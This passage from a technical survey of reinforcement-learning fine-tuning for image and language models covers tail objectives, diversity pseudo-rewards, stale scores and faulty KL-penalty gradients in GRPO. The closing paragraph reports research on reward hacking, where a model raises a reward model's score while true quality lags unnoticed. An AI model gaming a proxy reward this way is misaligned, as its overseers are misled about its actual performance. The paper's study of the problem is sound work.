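| Molecules | Average score, best 0.2% | – | 39.7 | 41.8 |

De Santi and colleagues put narrow regions of extreme cost or reward in the artificial problems to mislead methods that use only averages. The molecule result is much smaller but more informative, and it shows the expected tradeoff of a lower average for a better top end. They also increased the variety of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced for the prompt "A creative bridge design", but compared these only with images from the model before fine-tuning.

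Their classification of these objectives wrongly lists the average of the worst samples as concave and the average of the best samples as not concave. The reverse is true. In an even mixture of a policy that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0, the worst half of the samples averages 0, below the 0.5 that concavity requires, while the best half averages 1. The strong guarantee for concave objectives therefore applies to seeking rare successes but not to avoiding disasters, for which their weaker theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

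### One fixed reward for the tail

Flow Density Control runs a full fine-tuning job in every round. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, show that one job is enough for these two tail objectives. The average reward of the best fraction $\rho$ of samples equals

$$\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(r-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

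For a fixed threshold $t$, this is the average of an ordinary reward, and the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula. Exchanging the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over thresholds leaves a search for one number:

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\Big\{t+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\max(r-t,0)}{\beta\rho}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The expectation is over the pretrained model, so a developer can estimate it from one batch of samples before training. The developer then trains the model once on the fixed reward $\max(r-t^*,0)/\rho$.

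For example, if the pretrained model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $\rho=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is about 0.975. Training raises the share of samples above it from 2.5% to 10%. Finding such a fixed reward usually requires solving the original problem first, but here the reward depends on the policy only through one threshold, which is much easier to find. In a two-dimensional test, the successive distributions from Flow Density Control approached the one that Wang and colleagues compute directly.

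For the average of the worst samples, the fixed reward is $-\max(t^*-r,0)/\rho$, and $t^*$ maximises a similar expression. This expression is not concave in $t$ when rewards form two clusters, although Wang and colleagues state that it is strictly concave and that a gradient search therefore always finds the best threshold. If half the rewards are close to 0 and half are close to 1, with $\rho=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the expression has one peak of height 0 near $t=0$ and another of height 0.31 near $t=1$. A gradient search that starts too low stops at the first peak, where almost no sample gets a penalty and training has almost no effect. Trying a grid of thresholds avoids this problem and takes little extra computation.

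### Diversity at equal reward

A method can appear to preserve diversity just by training less, so Passaro and colleagues compare models at the first checkpoint where they reach a given reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, and the OCR task checks whether it shows the requested text. Their baseline, RAM, already penalises drift from the pretrained model, and they tried several strengths of this penalty.

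They add the pseudo-reward of one of three distributional penalties to RAM's advantages. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) version rewards an image for being far from the model's other images and close to images from the pretrained model. The Fréchet version penalises changes in the mean and covariance of image features. The DreamSim version only pushes images apart, using the similarity measure whose pseudo-reward is $-z(x)^\top m$.

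The table shows results at a reward of 0.96 on each task, averaged over three training runs. For RAM, the table uses the only penalty strength that reached 0.96 on GenEval and the best of those that reached 0.96 on OCR. Drift is a Fréchet distance from the pretrained model's images. Lower drift and higher diversity are better.

| Method | GenEval drift | GenEval diversity | OCR drift | OCR diversity |
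|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| RAM with MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| RAM with Fréchet | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| RAM with DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

As their pseudo-rewards suggest, the DreamSim version gives the most diversity, and the two versions that also pull towards the pretrained model reduce drift the most. The drift score somewhat favours the Fréchet version, which trains on the same kind of distance, but the MMD version does about as well without a feature extractor. The MMD version's gain in OCR diversity is within the variation between runs.

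This is the best controlled evidence here that a distributional pseudo-reward can achieve something that tuning an ordinary penalty does not. On GenEval, however, even the DreamSim version recovers only about 40% of the diversity that RAM loses. Each training step also takes 3–9% longer with the extra reward, and at the same penalty strength, training takes more steps to reach the target.

### What may not carry over to text

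Flow Density Control's solver follows the gradient of the pseudo-reward with respect to the sample. This gradient doesn't exist for text, which is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a version for language models would need policy gradients instead. Passaro and colleagues don't need the gradient with respect to the sample because they use the pseudo-reward only as a score for each sample, as GRPO does.

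The gains from distributional penalties could nevertheless be smaller for text. An image generator can't easily compute the probability of a finished image, so RAM penalises changes in the intermediate steps as a substitute for the KL divergence. The distributional penalties may help partly by compensating for the weakness of this substitute. A language model can compute the probability of each response exactly, so a correctly implemented KL penalty leaves less for them to correct.

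Distances are also harder to define for text than for images. The MMD version works on the generator's compressed images, where nearby points look alike. Two answers that differ by one digit or by the word "not" can have similar text embeddings but different or opposite meanings. Pairwise-GRPO's results on TriviaQA suggest that embeddings are good enough for short factual answers, but these are much easier to compare than long arguments or programs.

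The method of Wang and colleagues needs only rewards and a solver for KL-penalised problems, which should make it the easiest to transfer, but it assumes that rewards vary continuously. Programs that check mathematics or code usually return 0 or 1. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the average reward of the best fraction $\rho$ of its responses is then $\min(1,p/\rho)$. When $p<\rho$, this is just the expected reward divided by $\rho$, and when $p\geq\rho$, it is already at its maximum. Tail objectives are more promising for graded rewards, such as the speed of a program or a score from a reward model. Even then, improving the tail on each prompt would require a separate threshold for each one, and enough samples from the starting model to estimate it.

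## Language models: what the reduction leaves unsolved

Fine-tuning software for language models is generally designed for a reward that stays the same. A developer can score a response once, store the score, train another network to predict it, or check it a month later, because the score doesn't depend on the model that wrote the response. A pseudo-reward describes the objective only near one policy, so any of these practices can give wrong results once the policy changes.

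### Scores that go out of date

Suppose a developer wants more varied answers from a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The developer computes each answer's rarity bonus, $-\log\pi(y)$, once and reuses it in every update. Each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{0.1r}$, where $r$ is its bonus, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The last column shows the entropy if the developer instead recomputes the bonuses before every update.

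| Updates | Probability of rarest answer, frozen bonus | Average frozen bonus | Entropy, frozen bonus | Entropy, fresh bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 1.42 | 1.099 | 1.058 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 1.92 | 0.877 | 1.094 |
| 50 | 0.941 | 2.26 | 0.227 | 1.099 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 2.30 | 0.014 | 1.099 |

After ten updates with the frozen bonus, the answers are equally likely, which is the optimum. But the bonus is still 2.30 for the third answer and 0.36 for the first, so training continues past the optimum until the model almost always gives the third answer. The average bonus rises the whole time, so the training curve doesn't reveal the problem. A reward model that has learned to predict the bonus and a stored set of scored responses both fail in the same way.

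Taking several updates on one batch is a milder case. GRPO programs typically discourage changing any response's probability by more than about 20% per batch. If all changes stay within that limit, the old and new policies differ by at most 0.2 in $L_1$ distance, and the pseudo-reward overestimates the gain by at most $0.02L$. This bound is 0.04 for the squared distance to a target distribution, but 1.12 for pass@8, which is more than that objective's whole range.

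Programs that reuse samples often apply an importance weight, which is a response's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced it. The weight corrects for the change in probability but does not update the old score. For a KL penalty, the program can also recompute the score, because the model gives the current probability of any old response. The rarity of a final answer is harder to recompute, because it also depends on every other response that reaches the same answer.

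Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when training on old samples at least leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For a broad class of updates, they prove that this requires either importance weights for whole responses, or a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the optimal value of the penalised objective. Whole-response weights are extremely noisy. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. The KL option works because all responses have the same pseudo-reward at the optimum, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero for each, whichever policy produced the samples. The same argument should extend to other concave objectives with a KL penalty, but only if the program can compute the pseudo-reward at the current policy.

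### Scores that belong to a batch

Suppose an answer's reward is 1 minus its share of a group of eight responses. The same answer earns 0.875 if no other response reaches it and 0 if all eight do. A reviewer who sees only the response and its score can't tell whether the score is right, and a developer can't reuse the pair to train a different model. The program has to log the whole group for anyone to check the score. For KL penalties, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to common failures in this kind of training, similarly advises recording which estimator the program uses and where it enters the calculation. It also warns that the same GRPO recipe gives different results in three popular libraries because they average the loss differently.

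The average reward can't replace such checks. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) compares reward maximisation with training a model to match a target distribution $p$. The matching objective is $F(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, and its pseudo-reward is $p(y)/\pi(y)$. The average of this pseudo-reward is $\sum_y p(y)=1$ for every policy that gives each response some probability. If the target is an even split between A and B and the model answers A 90% of the time, the rewards are 0.56 for A and 5 for B. Once the model matches the target, both rewards are 1. The divergence falls from 0.51 to 0, but the average reward is 1 throughout.

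The average reward, the usual baseline, normally changes with every update. Because it is constant here, a program can estimate it from all past samples. Korbak and colleagues found that subtracting it made training more stable and reduced the number of samples needed.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar reward. It divides the reward $r(o)$ of an outcome by the outcome's probability $p_\pi(o)$, and its objective is the average of this quotient minus a KL penalty. As written, that average equals $\sum_o r(o)$, which does not depend on the policy as long as every outcome has nonzero probability. The method makes sense only if the implementation treats the divided reward as a constant when differentiating. The reward term then has the same gradient as $\sum_o r(o)\log p_\pi(o)$, which is highest when outcomes occur in proportion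 to their rewards.

### Critics and normalised advantages

Many reinforcement learning programs train a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. When the reward keeps changing, the critic's predictions lag behind the true value. If each update closes 5% of the gap while the true value drifts by 0.01, the lag settles at about 0.2. This error adds noise to the gradient but no bias if the program only subtracts the prediction as a baseline. But many actor-critic methods also use the prediction in place of later rewards, and then the error biases the gradient.

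Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that their simple baseline is safe because it uses one setting of the parameters at a time, and that methods combining several settings run into further difficulties when the reward depends on the policy. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no critic. A program that needs a critic could train it on the fixed part of the reward and compute the part that depends on the policy directly.

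GRPO divides centred rewards by the group's standard deviation, which changes the objective even for 0/1 rewards and can also cancel the weight on a diversity bonus. Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and five use one method, two use another and one uses a third. The reward is 1 for correctness plus $\lambda$ times a rarity bonus of 1 minus the method's share. Subtracting the mean reward removes the correctness reward, since all eight responses receive it, and dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $\lambda$. The advantages for the three methods are −0.76, 1.07 and 1.68, whether $\lambda$ is 10 or 0.001.

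Passaro and colleagues avoid this by normalising only the task reward and then adding the distributional term. In effect, this multiplies $\lambda$ by the standard deviation of the task reward. With 0/1 rewards, the distributional term has about one fifth as much weight on a prompt with a 99% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate.

Normalisation also causes problems near the optimum, where the true pseudo-rewards are nearly equal. Most of the remaining differences within a group are sampling noise, and normalisation magnifies them, so the steps don't shrink as the policy approaches its target. Dividing by a constant instead avoids this.

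### Statistics that one prompt's group lacks

One goal in Korbak and colleagues' experiments was for half of a model's texts, generated without a prompt, to mention a woman. For a chatbot, such a target makes sense only as an average over prompts, since a biography of Marie Curie should mention a woman every time. If $m$ is the overall share of texts that mention a woman and the objective is $-(m-0.5)^2$, the pseudo-reward is $-2(m-0.5)$ for each text that mentions a woman and zero for the others. A batch of 2,048 responses to varied prompts would estimate $m$ to within about 0.01, but eight responses about Marie Curie provide almost no information about it.

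Some functionals require estimates of many quantities, not just one. The Fréchet penalty of Passaro and colleagues depends on the covariance of image features, which a small group of samples can't determine, so they keep a moving average of the features' statistics over all prompts. Pooling across prompts can change what the functional measures. If a model always answers A to one prompt and B to another, the pooled distribution has an entropy of $\log 2$, even though the answer to each prompt never varies. A moving average also includes samples from older policies, so a longer window reduces noise but makes the statistics more out of date.

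A functional defined over meanings needs a rule for when two texts mean the same thing. If the rule counts "Paris" and "the city of Paris" as different answers, a diversity bonus rewards rewording. The rule's mistakes become part of $F$, and training will tend to exploit them.

### Responses that never appear

The pseudo-reward $p(y)/\pi(y)$ is largest for responses that the model has almost stopped giving. If the target gives a response 10% of the time and the model gives it once in a million, its pseudo-reward is 100,000, but only about one in 125,000 groups of eight responses will contain it. The gradient estimates are correct on average but of no practical use, because nearly all of them miss the response and the rare estimate that includes it is enormous.

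*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a correction that uses the correct responses in a group, so the method has to drop the correction for any group that has none. Drawing some responses from the reference model helps if that model still produces the missing correct responses. If neither the policy nor the reference model produces them, someone has to supply an example.

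### How KL penalties went wrong in practice

The KL penalty should be an easy case, because a program can compute its pseudo-reward exactly for any response. Early work on language models, from 2017 onwards, subtracted the log-ratio from the reward. Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this works only because the second term of the product rule vanishes for the log-ratio. For most pseudo-rewards that term doesn't vanish, and for $p/\pi$ it cancels the correct gradient exactly.

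GRPO, introduced in 2024, instead puts $u-1-\log u$ in the loss, with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ as before. Practitioners call this expression K3. According to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the designers justified K3 by its accuracy as an estimate of the divergence, which does not imply that its gradient is accurate. The table compares the two versions' coefficients on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. A positive coefficient lowers the response's probability, and a negative one raises it.

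| Current probability relative to reference | Correct multiplier | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

K3 applies nearly the same correction to a response that has become 10 times as common as to one that has become 100 times as common, so it restrains the model least where drift is greatest. For responses that have become rare, its corrections can grow without limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the laboratory that created GRPO, links these unbounded corrections to noisy updates and unstable training.

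K3 in the loss also leads to a different policy, because on average it penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimal policy under this penalty as $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives a good response (reward 1) half the time and a bad response (reward 0) the other half. With $\beta=1$, the correct optimum gives the good response 73% of the time and the K3 optimum 71%. With $\beta=0.1$, the correct optimum gives the bad response about once in 22,000 responses, and the K3 optimum about once in 21.

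Tang and Munos's experiments fit this pattern. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, it stayed close to the reference, and both gradients gave about the same reward at a given divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, so the two distributions started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 made little progress.

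They also found that many programs mishandle sequences by computing a separate KL gradient for each token and adding them up. An early token also affects what follows, and a harmless opening can lead to a passage that the reference model would never write. In the full gradient, each token's term therefore also includes the log-ratios of all later tokens. In the imitation experiment, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than any token-by-token version. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers a less noisy estimator of the gradient that is still unbiased.

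In ordinary fine-tuning with $\beta=0.05$, Shah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics, and 19% higher on science questions, with the log-ratio in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. Because the two models show opposite patterns, we can't predict from them which subject will gain more.

They also tried K3 in the reward, and training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$. The product rule suggests a reason. In the one-step case, K3 in the reward and K3 in the loss each supply one of its two terms, which add up to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting the loss term shows that the reward term alone is the gradient of

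$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

and a model can lower this difference without limit by dropping responses that the reference model gives. The intended penalty on drift becomes a reward for collapse.

Several fixes exist. Tang and Munos show, as do Liu and colleagues, that differentiating half the squared log-ratio on fresh samples gives the correct gradient in the one-step case, although half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that this gradient becomes biased on old samples. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO leaves out an importance weight on its KL term. Multiplying K3 by this weight and differentiating the product corrects the token-level gradient. This works even on fresh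 samples, where the weight equals 1, because the derivative of the weight supplies the missing term. DeepSeek adopted this fix for V3.2, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) applies the same method to the log-ratio.

It is less clear how much the missing weight matters. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and with four variants of their own. GRPO finished at 37.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the variants finished at between 45.4% and 59.4%. But the variants also used different clipping, filtered prompts and a regularly updated reference model. DAPO, whose designers suggested removing the KL penalty, reached 54.4%, so most of the gain over GRPO may not come from the penalty's gradient.

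An incorrect penalty can still stabilize training. Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which the samples come from policies several updates old. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with either the log-ratio in the reward or K3 in the loss remained stable.

In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* still said that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the KL gradient wrong, and advised developers to put the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt the weighted version of K3. If so many implementations get a pseudo-reward with a one-line formula wrong, mistakes are likely with less familiar ones. An easy safeguard is to compare the program's gradient with the exact one on a toy problem. Shah and colleagues did this with short binary sequences, and the bias was clear.

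### What small steps and fresh samples fix

Takakura and colleagues' algorithm uses no critic. At each iteration it draws a new group, recomputes the pseudo-reward and takes a small step. This removes critic lag and most of the trouble with outdated scores. Developers don't need to refresh the scores at every update. In the three-answer example, $m$ updates with a frozen bonus have the same effect as one update $m$ times as large. Training still converges, slowly, if the program recomputes the bonus every 19 updates, but if it does so every 20, the model alternates forever between its starting policy and one that gives the rarest answer 61% of the time.

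Fresh groups require more sampling, which is slow for long responses, and the purpose of asynchronous training is to avoid that delay. Fresh groups also don't make a score meaningful outside its batch, supply statistics across prompts, or expose the model to responses it never gives.

### What no optimiser can supply

In their paper on KL penalties, Korbak and colleagues separate the task of choosing the distribution a model should have from the task of training the model to have it. A perfect optimiser would complete only the training task. If the developer has chosen the wrong $F$, better training may make the result worse.

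The direction of the KL divergence is one such choice. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that raising $\beta$ sharply reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the divergence in the penalty, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ fell much more slowly. The second divergence is large when the trained model has dropped responses that the reference model gives. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and the trained model gives one of them only once in a million attempts. The first divergence is then 0.69, the most it can be in this example, and the second is 6.2. A developer who wants the trained model to retain every line of reasoning has to build that goal into $F$.

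Limits on what the model can represent also affect the choice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a very small $\beta$ favours collapse when the model can't reach the ideal distribution. Suppose a model can either give valid answers 99% of the time with a divergence of 1 from the reference, or give one answer that is always valid with a divergence of 10. With a reward of 1 for validity, the second policy scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.0011, so an optimiser that picks it is maximising the objective correctly.

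The scores inside $F$ can also be wrong. Korbak and colleagues stress that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want, and that people disagree. In two well-known projects, annotators comparing responses agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. A pseudo-reward inherits these errors and may add those of a feature extractor or a rule for matching answers.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that such errors can go unnoticed when only the reward model's score is monitored. It compares lowering $\beta$ with periodically making the current model the new reference. In theory, solving the penalised problem $k$ times with such resets gives the same policy as solving it once with $\beta/k$. In the experiments, both methods reached the same score from the reward model, but the true reward was significantly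 higher with resets.
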